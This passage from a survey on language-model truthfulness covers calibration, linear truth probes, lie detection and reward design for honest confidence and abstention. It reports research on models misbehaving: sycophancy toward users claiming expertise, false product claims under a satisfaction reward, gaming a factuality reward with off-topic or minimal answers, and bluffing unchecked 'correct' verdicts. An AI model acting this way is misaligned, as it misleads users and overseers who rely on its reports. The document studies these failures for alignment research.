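On a factual benchmark, high confidence might mean only that the model has seen the answer many times. Researchers can rule this out by asking about events after the model's training text ends. Always answering 50% to such yes-or-no questions gives a Brier score of 0.25.

Halawi and colleagues tested language models on forecasting in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024). Their system searched for news articles published before the date of the forecast, had language models summarise them and estimate a probability, and combined several estimates. On questions from forecasting websites, it had a Brier score of 0.179, where lower is better. The combined forecasts of the sites' users scored 0.149, and the best model without the system scored about 0.21. The system tended to hedge, so it fell furthest behind the human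 crowd when the crowd was almost certain.

In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported results from ForecastBench, a test that uses only questions nobody can yet answer. After adjustment for question difficulty, GPT-4.5, the best model at the time, had a Brier score of 0.101. Superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records, did better, at 0.081. Both results predate the models in the table above by a year or more, so they are better evidence of what models can do at all than of how today's models compare with people.

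Scores such as the Brier score measure more than calibration. They also reward resolution, which is how well forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. A forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning may be perfectly calibrated, but has zero resolution. To beat that forecaster's Brier score, a model has to give higher probabilities, on average, to the events that happen than to those that don't, by enough to outweigh any miscalibration. This bears on whether the model tracks truth. Friday's election result can't affect a forecast made on Monday, but both can depend on what voters think, which reaches the model through polls and news reports. If opinion had been different, the polls would have been different, and so would the forecast.

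### Calibrated on which questions?

A calibration figure is an average over a particular set of questions, and it may hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a model states 70% confidence in every answer about medicine, but is right 95% of the time about common diseases and 45% of the time about rare ones. On a test with equal numbers of questions about each, it is right 70% of the time, so its calibration is perfect. But for a specialist who asks only about rare diseases, it is overconfident by 25 percentage points.

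The same thing can happen whenever people's questions differ from those in the test. For example, Kadavath and colleagues' models had difficulty with P(IK) on new tasks. Anyone relying on a model's confidence in a specialized field therefore has to check it against known answers from that field, and check again when the developer replaces the model.

Good resolution on familiar questions also doesn't show what determines a model's confidence. A model may be more confident that Canberra is the capital of Australia than about a stranger's birthday because its training text mentions Canberra far more often. Confidence based only on familiarity would usually separate right answers from wrong ones, since claims that people repeat are mostly true. But it would be just as high for an equally familiar myth, such as the belief that red enrages bulls.

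## Do models separate true from false internally?

High confidence may show only that a claim is familiar, and a model's answers can contradict information it has. In *Machine Bullshit*, for example, training a model for customer satisfaction led it to claim that products had certain features after it had read that they didn't. Some researchers have therefore examined models' internal activity. If that activity differs between true and false statements, a program could use the difference to detect falsehoods that a model states confidently, and developers might be able to use it to make answers more truthful.

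### How a probe works

As a model processes a statement, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, each list contains 4,096 numbers. A probe is a separate, much simpler program that classifies the statement as true or false using only one of these lists, usually the one for the last token. Researchers train it on activations from statements they already know to be true or false.

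The usual kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆

The probe's weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, which researchers call a truth direction. One simple way to find it is to subtract the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones. For example, if a model had only two activations, and they averaged (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones, the direction would be (2, 0), and the probe would use only the first activation.

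Many of the results below are AUC scores. The AUC is the probability that the probe scores a random true statement higher than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect probe gives 1, and a probe that ranks every pair backwards gives 0.

### The early probes and negation

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on about 6,000 statements covering six subjects, such as animals, cities and inventions. They trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, to see whether what it had learned applied to a new subject. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment on a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and got accuracies between 69% and 97%, depending on the subject and layer.

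They then tested the probes on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which were rare in the original data. These are the results for layer 56 of 60:

| Test statements | Science | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 82% | 77% |
| Negated sentences | 37% | 46% |
| Negated sentences, after training on negations about the other subject | 57% | 63% |

An accuracy of 37% is worse than guessing. The probes had apparently learned a feature that correlates with truth in plain sentences but not in negated ones, such as how strongly the words are associated with each other.

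Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to do without labels. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* describes their 2022 method as searching for a direction that treats statements and their negations consistently. Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method also generalised badly, and Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that arbitrary features can pass its consistency test.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that linear truth directions worked across different sets of statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared their results with those of a classifier given only the wording. After training on both "larger than" and "smaller than" number comparisons, the wording classifier scored 0.49 on Spanish–English translations, about the same as guessing. Marks and Tegmark's probes scored 0.97, so they were not relying on wording alone. But when trained on "larger than"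 alone and tested on "smaller than", the probe scored only 0.07 on a 13-billion-parameter model and 0.55 on a 70-billion-parameter model. Presumably the smaller model's probe had learned a shortcut, such as classifying sentences that begin with large numbers as true.

### Four standards for a belief

Even a probe that handles negation may be detecting something other than truth. Researchers need settled facts to train and test it, and settled facts also tend to be widely believed and easy to verify online. A probe for "true and believed by most Westerners" could get the same score as a probe for truth. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore propose four standards for calling an internal representation a belief. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

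- **Accuracy.** It is mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to have the answer.
- **Coherence.** Its verdicts fit together logically. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false.
- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading it works across subjects.
- **Use.** The model relies on it to produce its output. If we altered the representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" to mark it as false, the model should become less likely to recommend an umbrella in the rain.

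Probes are now accurate, at least for simple facts, but their coherence depends partly on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the probes almost always ranked false negated sentences above true ones, but in the middle layers they ranked them correctly. This difference between layers can't fully explain the earlier failures, because Levinstein and Herrmann probed late layers of an older model.

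Another remedy is to model negation explicitly when fitting the direction. *Social Priors* (2026) did this with a method from Lennart Bürger and colleagues, and the resulting direction perfectly separated true from false among both plain and negated sentences. On new statements, the median AUC across 15 models was 0.96, but with a threshold strict enough to limit false alarms to 1%, the probe typically detected only half of the cases it should have.

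### One direction or many?

The evidence is mixed on whether models represent truth in the same way across different kinds of statements. Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on single sums, such as 37 + 15 = 52, also worked well on facts about cities. But probes trained on simple facts failed on sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. So the activations contained some information about whether statements with longer lists were true, but in a different direction from the one learned on shorter lists. For sums with two or three operations, true and false statements were hard to separate, perhaps because these small models had not worked out the answers.

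In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. The researchers then collected cases where the model had changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise, and paired them with cases where it had kept its answer. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth had an AUC of about 0.55 on these cases, barely better than guessing.

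A probe trained on all the kinds of truth together worked on all of them, including sycophancy. So a shared direction exists, but a probe trained on one kind doesn't reliably find it. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have both general and specialised truth directions. Training after pretraining seems to make these directions less alike. In the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model, probes trained on ordinary truths had an AUC of 0.74 on sycophancy, compared with 0.62 in the chat version.

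This is a problem for lie detection, because the lies that matter most may be of a kind the probe wasn't trained on. *Did you lie?* found that when a prompt told the model to lie, detectors worked better on more capable models. But every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse when researchers had trained the model to lie.

The conversation can also change a probe's output. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model may represent a claim as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end, or the reverse. The changes mostly affected claims relevant to the conversation, while representations of general facts stayed stable.

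### Truth, or what people are likely to write?

Role-play helps to test whether probes detect only what is likely to be written. A model playing Charles Darwin should say that an invisible "aether" carries light, so the likely text is false. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical characters. They scaled the probe's scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

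The training made the model answer in character, but it raised the probe's scores for falsehoods the characters would have believed by only 0.05. When challenged, the model defended these falsehoods 14% of the time. A more intensive form of character training raised the scores by 0.12, and the model defended the falsehoods 62% of the time. The probe was therefore not simply predicting what the model would say. The role still affected its scores, which were consistently higher for falsehoods the character would have believed than for other falsehoods on the same topics.

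Sturgeon and colleagues accept that their probes may track coherence or how likely a statement is to appear in text. Their experiment is evidence against the probes tracking what is likely in the current conversation. But the training text contains both Darwin's errors and their corrections, and the corrections are presumably more common today, so the probes could still be tracking how common a statement is in that text. The small networks that Ravfogel and colleagues trained had learned to treat the usual answer in their training text as the true one.

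A better test uses facts that nobody has written down. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave models a series of moves for an ant on a grid, followed by a claim about where it ended up. Each false position was the true endpoint of another ant's path, so the position alone didn't reveal whether the claim was true. With two or three short moves, a probe separated true claims from false ones with an AUC of 0.70. Popular belief can't explain this result, because people had no beliefs about where the ant ended up. But the signal was weak, and it nearly disappeared on longer paths, where the AUC fell to 0.58.

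### Information that the answers leave out

Villuri and colleagues also asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from the given premises. Half were valid, and the other half each contained one change that made them invalid. The model answered "yes" every time, so it was right half the time. Yet a probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, even on forms of argument that the probe had not been trained on.

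Most of this information was also in the model's output. Before it answers, the model computes a score for "yes" and a score for "no". The "yes" score was always higher, so the model always answered "yes", but the difference tended to be larger for valid conclusions (AUC 0.89). For example, if the difference were 5 for a valid conclusion and 3 for an invalid one, requiring a difference of at least 4 for a "yes" would classify both correctly. Adjusting this threshold alone raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%, and showing it four worked examples had nearly the same effect.

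In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's AUC was only 0.008 higher than the score difference's. So a model can carry information that its answers don't express, but reading it may not require a probe. Villuri and colleagues also warn that when models write free-form answers, a successful probe doesn't show that the model has hidden knowledge, because a classifier using ten visible features of the answers did at least as well as the probes.

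### Statements the model has no information about

A probe with only two labels classifies every statement as true or false, even when the model has no basis for either, as with a statement about a town it has never encountered. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, therefore added a third class, "neither". They also questioned earlier probes' assumptions that researchers' labels match what the model has learned and that the last token's representation contains the whole signal.

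They tested 16 models, with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. For the third class they invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Older probes often confidently labelled such statements true or false, even when allowed to decline a verdict. Their own method examines every token and combines three probes, one for each class. It classified statements more accurately and transferred better between subjects. The directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, so the signal that a statement is not true differs from the signal that it is false.

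A model could use a reliable "neither" signal to decide when to abstain. However, the probe may have learned to recognise unusual names. A false claim about a stranger's birthday contains an ordinary name and a real date, and nobody has shown that this probe would recognise that the model has no information about it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad accept that researchers should test more natural examples.

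### Does steering make answers more truthful?

Researchers test whether a model uses a truth direction by adding it to the model's activations as it runs and seeing how the output changes, a method called steering. Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced a well-known version in 2023. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), they trained a probe on each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, and altered the heads whose probes were most accurate. Sturgeon and colleagues cite this work as evidence that steering can make models more truthful.

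More recent results are modest. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-8B on 1,024 short factual questions and measured the ratio of its probability for the right answer to its probability for a wrong one. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the logarithm of this ratio by 0.05 on average, which would make a right answer that was twice as likely as the wrong one about 2.1 times as likely. The general direction lowered the logarithm by 0.07. The specific directions helped most when the model already favoured the right answer, and they did not reliably turn wrong answers into right ones.

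Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad steered models along their "true" direction just before the last word of statements such as "The city of Riga is in Latvia". This affected the right word differently from a random word, so the direction does influence the output. But they report only the size of the difference, not its sign, and a random word is a much easier comparison than a plausible error such as "Estonia". There is therefore some evidence that models use this direction, but it is limited. The general directions that best detect falsehoods may not be the ones a model relies on when it answers.

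### Does a model contain anything that could be true?

Mácha (2026), in *Language Without Propositions*, argues that models hallucinate because they have no internal representation of propositions. A proposition is the claim a sentence expresses, which can be true or false. According to Mácha, models represent only tokens and the relations between them, so nothing in the model can be true or false, and truth can't constrain what it writes. A representation counts as a proposition on this account only if it is a separate unit with a truth value, developers can find and change it independently, and something ties it to a checkable fact.

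The best evidence for Mácha's view comes from attempts to correct single facts. When researchers edited a model to give Windhoek as the capital of Namibia, it became less likely to give Moscow as the capital of Russia. This would be surprising if the model stored each fact separately. Other results suggest that models don't mark all truths in the same way, which also fits Mácha's view.

An experiment by Villuri and colleagues counts against the stronger claim that models represent only words. Some of their invalid conclusions rearranged the words of the valid ones, for instance by swapping which of two pieces of software had been built and which had been tested. The probe still separated these conclusions from valid ones with an AUC of 0.90, so the model must have represented something about how the words combined, beyond their individual meanings.

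Mácha accepts that probes have found directions associated with truth, and that models represent individual propositions, spread across many vectors. Mácha's remaining claim is that a model must store propositions separately to be truthful. The editing experiments show that entangled storage makes facts hard to change, but not that it prevents models from stating them correctly. The claim also can't explain why some models guess much less often than others on the same questions, unless the models that guess less store facts differently.

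Mácha proposes a design in which each basic proposition would have its own vector, as a research programme rather than a working system. Such a model would still have to abstain when asked about facts missing from its training text, such as a stranger's birthday.

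## Can training reward truth directly?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program grades a model's answers using a known solution, code tests or a proof checker. This makes training depend on whether the answers are true, which the argument from training assumes never happens. Developers have used RLVR mostly for mathematics and programming, but since 2025 researchers have tried to extend it to factual questions and to models' stated confidence.

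### How a check changes the reward

In a common algorithm called GRPO, the model answers the same question several times. The training program scores each answer, subtracts the group's average score, and adjusts the weights to make above-average answers more probable and below-average ones less probable.

Suppose a model answers a question eight times, giving a popular misconception six times and the truth twice. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average score is 0.25. The true answers score 0.75 above the average and the false ones 0.25 below, so training makes the truth more probable, even though it started as the less plausible answer. Pretraining on text that contained the two answers in the same proportions would have left the misconception at 75%. If the fact and the answer key had both been different, the same procedure would have strengthened the other answer, so the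 reward tracks the truth as well as the key does.

If all eight answers are wrong, however, they score the same as the average, so the model learns nothing from the question. RLVR mainly helps a model make better use of what it already has. To learn a stranger's birthday this way, it would first have to guess the date by luck, and a correct guess would teach it nothing about anyone else's.

### Why a right-or-wrong reward encourages guessing

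*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual reward gives a lucky guess the same score as a well-founded answer, and "I don't know" the same score as an error. Accuracy benchmarks create the same incentive to guess, but this reward directly shapes the model's weights.

Shi, Zhao and Song measured the effect in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025), using mathematics problems that have no definite answer. They had OpenAI's o3-mini alter competition problems, for instance by deleting a necessary fact. In one original problem, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive whole numbers starting at 1, and the rest average 35 7/17. The erased number is 7. When the problem no longer said where the list started, a model trained in the usual way assumed that the list had 18 numbers and answered 37.

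Ordinary RLVR reduced some models' refusal rates on unanswerable problems by more than 80%. After this training, none of the four models declined more than 16% of the unanswerable questions in any of three test sets. Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the model for replying "I don't know" to those. Three of the models then declined between 70% and 99% of the unanswerable questions, including factual ones such as where all aliens are located. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly improved on the unanswerable mathematics questions. Accuracy on answerable problems usually fell by a few points, and by as much as 10 on one small set of competition problems.

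The transfer from mathematics to factual questions is encouraging but hard to interpret. The factual test contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that had learned to decline every factual question would have scored 100%. The tests with answerable questions were all mathematical, so they would not have revealed this behavior.

Training for reasoning can also make a model's factual statements less accurate. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) compared two reasoning models with similar models that don't reason at length. They split long answers into separate claims and searched the web for evidence. The evidence supported 55.0% of claims from DeepSeek-V3 but 44.7% from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and 51.4% from Qwen-2.5-32B but 38.3% from the reasoning model QwQ-32B. The researchers suggest that the reasoning models did worse because their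 training concentrated on mathematics and code and overlooked factual accuracy, but the models in each pair may differ in other ways too.

OpenAI's PersonQA results, in which o3 invented facts about people twice as often as o1, support the same conclusion. The smaller reasoning model o4-mini had an even higher hallucination rate, 48%, but its result is weaker evidence because a small model is likely to have memorized fewer facts. The software developer Simon Willison noted that OpenAI seemed to have shared no further details of the test (Willison (2025)).

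### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues' remedy is to have the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 after its answer, and to subtract a Brier penalty from the usual reward. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

reward = c − (q − c)²

A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

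p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

In the last form, (q − p)² is never negative, so the best confidence to state is q = p, which makes the expected reward p². Because p² rises with p, the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. For example, an answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average if the model states 70%, but only 0.40 if it states 100%. An answer with a 30% chance earns at most 0.09 on average.

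The Brier penalty alone would not work. A model could avoid it entirely by giving an absurd answer with a stated confidence of zero. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, has the same problem even with the bonus for correctness. The expected reward for an honest report is then

p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

This is negative for any p between 0 and about 65%. If a model's best answer has a 50% chance of being right, giving it loses 0.19 on average. The model would score higher by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence. Increasing the bonus lowers the 65% threshold but never removes the problem. The Brier penalty avoids the problem because that penalty can never exceed 1.

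Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions so that the model would often lack information. They tested it on HotpotQA and six other sets of questions.

| Reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other tests | Calibration error on other tests |
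|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right or wrong, with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained only on whether its answers were right got 37% of HotpotQA questions wrong and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same as if it had claimed to be certain every time. The Brier penalty almost eliminated this overconfidence and lowered accuracy by about one point. On mathematics, it reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, and accuracy again changed little.

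The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the researchers had never trained the ordinary model to state a confidence and obtained one by adding a sentence to the end of its output. Most of the improvement still came from the reward. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence lowered its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained with the penalty had an error of 0.09 without that analysis.

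On unfamiliar questions, the stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers when only one could be right, so the figures totaled more than 100%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the reward as an incentive for calibration, not a guarantee, because limited data, imperfect optimization and unfamiliar questions can prevent a model from reaching the optimum.

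Later work varies the method. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that developers can train a model's confidence without changing how it chooses its answers. The best average confidence on a question is then the share of the model's answers that are right. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) trains models on the gap between the outcome they predict and the one a checker reports. Performance and calibration both improved, including on a multi-step personal-assistant task.

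### Rewarding "I don't know"

A model trained with the Brier penalty always answers, leaving the user to disregard low-confidence answers. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead taught models to abstain, using a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. As with a one-point penalty on a benchmark, a model should then answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right.

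The three-way reward matters most on questions the model can't answer. If half of its attempts are wrong and half are "I don't know", a right-or-wrong reward gives them all the same score, so the model learns nothing from them. The three-way reward scores the abstentions above the average, so they become more common. If some of the attempts are right, they raise the average, and training favors abstaining less.

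Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on one set of factual questions and tested it on that set and three others. The table gives the averages when the model could also read retrieved documents.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original chatbot | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | 41% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 52% |
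| Three-way reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 70% |

The three-way reward produced about 8 percentage points fewer right answers than the right-or-wrong reward, and 29 points fewer wrong ones. This is a net gain if a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good. Without retrieved documents, the share of wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5%, while the share of right answers fell only from 32.1% to 31.0%.

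Developers can also choose how cautious the model should be by setting the reward for abstaining. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1, an answer with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average. If abstaining earns a, the model earns more on average by answering when p is above (1 + a)/2. Wei and colleagues tried setting a to −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. On the set used for training, the models abstained on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of the questions, and their wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% and then 15.8%.

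*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains models that use a search engine and varies the reward for abstaining by question. The reward is roughly 1 − p, where p is the estimated chance of success, so it is largest on the questions the model is most likely to get wrong. The training also reduces this reward to keep the model from abstaining too much.

### Checking long answers against sources

A biography or an explanation may contain dozens of claims, and no answer key covers them all. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used a language model to extract the claims and compare each with web search results. Their basic reward was F/(T + 1), where T is the number of claims and F is the number that the search results supported.

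The model trained on this reward found ways to exploit it. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details, and offered information on immigration law instead. It then wrote a long series of correct statements on that subject. Adding a reward for the number of supported claims made this worse. The share of supported claims rose from 69.7% to 74.5%, but another model, GPT-4o, rated the answers better than the original model's only 36.9% of the time, down from 43.5%.

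Adding a bonus for answers that a judge model preferred to the original model's answers fixed most of this. The share of supported claims was 68.1%, compared with 45.0% before any of this training, and GPT-4o preferred the new answers 54.4% of the time. The average answer contained 29.0 supported claims instead of 23.5. No people checked these results, and the training and the final evaluation used the same general method of checking claims, though with different models. Some of the gain may therefore reflect what the method accepts rather than what is true.

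*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward. A second model compares the whole answer with retrieved web pages, and the reward is 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it also earns 1. A model trained only on this reward could learn to abstain every time, but the training also penalizes it for moving away from the starting model.

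Right answers and abstentions get the same reward, so the ideal solution to the preference-training formula keeps them in their original proportions and almost eliminates wrong answers. Suppose the starting model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, answers wrongly 75% of the time and says "I don't know" 5% of the time. The ideal solution would answer correctly 80% of the time and abstain 20% of the time. If the model started with only 1% right answers and 5% abstentions, the ideal solution would abstain 83% of the time. A real network can't match this exactly, because it has no way to pick out the right date for a stranger, but it can learn that it should usually abstain on such questions.

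The experiments fit this account. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the trained version of Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of questions, and the share it answered wrongly fell from 71.2% to 26.8%. When told to guess, it was as accurate as before training, so it had not forgotten facts. The average number of claims in its biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. When the penalty for moving away from the starting model was too weak, the model exploited the reward by writing very short, uninformative answers.

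*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) applies a similar check to the reasoning itself. It splits the reasoning into sentences and uses a language model to check whether the evidence supports each one, so that a model can't get the full reward for a right answer reached through false statements.

### When the checker is wrong or covers only one answer

In all these methods, including the derivation of the Brier reward, "right" means "accepted by the checker". The Brier reward is therefore highest on average when the model's stated confidence equals the chance that the checker will accept its answer. Suppose a model's answers are always true, but the answer key is out of date for 10% of the questions. If the model can't tell which questions those are, it gets the most reward by stating 90% confidence. If it can tell, it gets more reward by switching to the outdated answers on those questions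 and stating full confidence.

A checker can also be too strict. When Wei and colleagues replaced their judge model with simple rules for comparing answers, the trained model abstained on about 96% of the questions and got all the others wrong. Presumably the rules rejected many right answers for their wording, so the model learned that it did better by abstaining. Damani and colleagues avoided a similar problem in mathematics by using only problems with numerical answers, which a program can compare almost perfectly.

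A program can often confirm a model's claim that a function is buggy, but not its claim that the function is correct. If the model answers "buggy" and gives an input on which the function fails, the program can run the function on that input. But no ordinary set of tests can confirm that a function is correct for every input. The experiment in *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) therefore gave a reward of b for the verdict "correct" without checking it, and r for "buggy" with a valid counterexample. If the model's counterexamples work with probability p, it gets b for certain by calling a buggy function correct, and pr on average by trying to show the bug. Training should therefore favor honesty only if pr is greater than b.

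One of their models found valid counterexamples 73.5% of the time, so the reward for a counterexample would have to be at least 1.36 times the reward for an unchecked "correct". In seven experimental conditions with code, logic puzzles and school mathematics, no model trained with pr above b ended up bluffing on most questions. Models usually did when pr was below b, unless they improved quickly enough at finding valid proofs or counterexamples. Setting the reward for counterexamples too high caused the opposite error. When pr was three times b, two code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

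On the simpler logic puzzles, the researchers could still use a linear probe fitted before this training to read the truth from models that had learned to bluff. The training had changed the models' answers but left the information intact, as training for customer satisfaction did in *Machine Bullshit*.

### Questions that nobody can check

Many requests, such as those for career advice or an interpretation of a novel, have no answer key, test or proof to check a response against. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) offers a possible reason. It reports experiments in which small models were trained with either a checker or a reward model, on prompts ranging from mathematics to open-ended chat. Training on chat with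 a reward model improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics with a checker. But sustained improvement on open-ended tasks required a reward model. With a checker, improvement on those tasks soon levelled off, whatever the prompts.

Training with a reward model can again reward approval rather than truth. Chen, Asai and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with a judge model that rated the overall quality of its answers. The share of false claims in its long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale, because the judge gave more weight to detail.

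Truthfulness learned on checkable questions might still carry over to the rest. The evidence so far shows partial transfer between subjects. Damani and colleagues' model was better calibrated on subjects it had not been trained on, and Wei and colleagues' model, trained only on factual questions, also gave fewer wrong answers to school mathematics problems (12.7% instead of 16.3%). But these tests all used questions with known answers, since researchers need the answers to measure the transfer. A model might learn to recognize the kinds of questions that have known answers and be truthful only on those. Researchers could look for this by training models on questions that are easy to check and testing them on ones that only an expert's investigation or a later event can settle.
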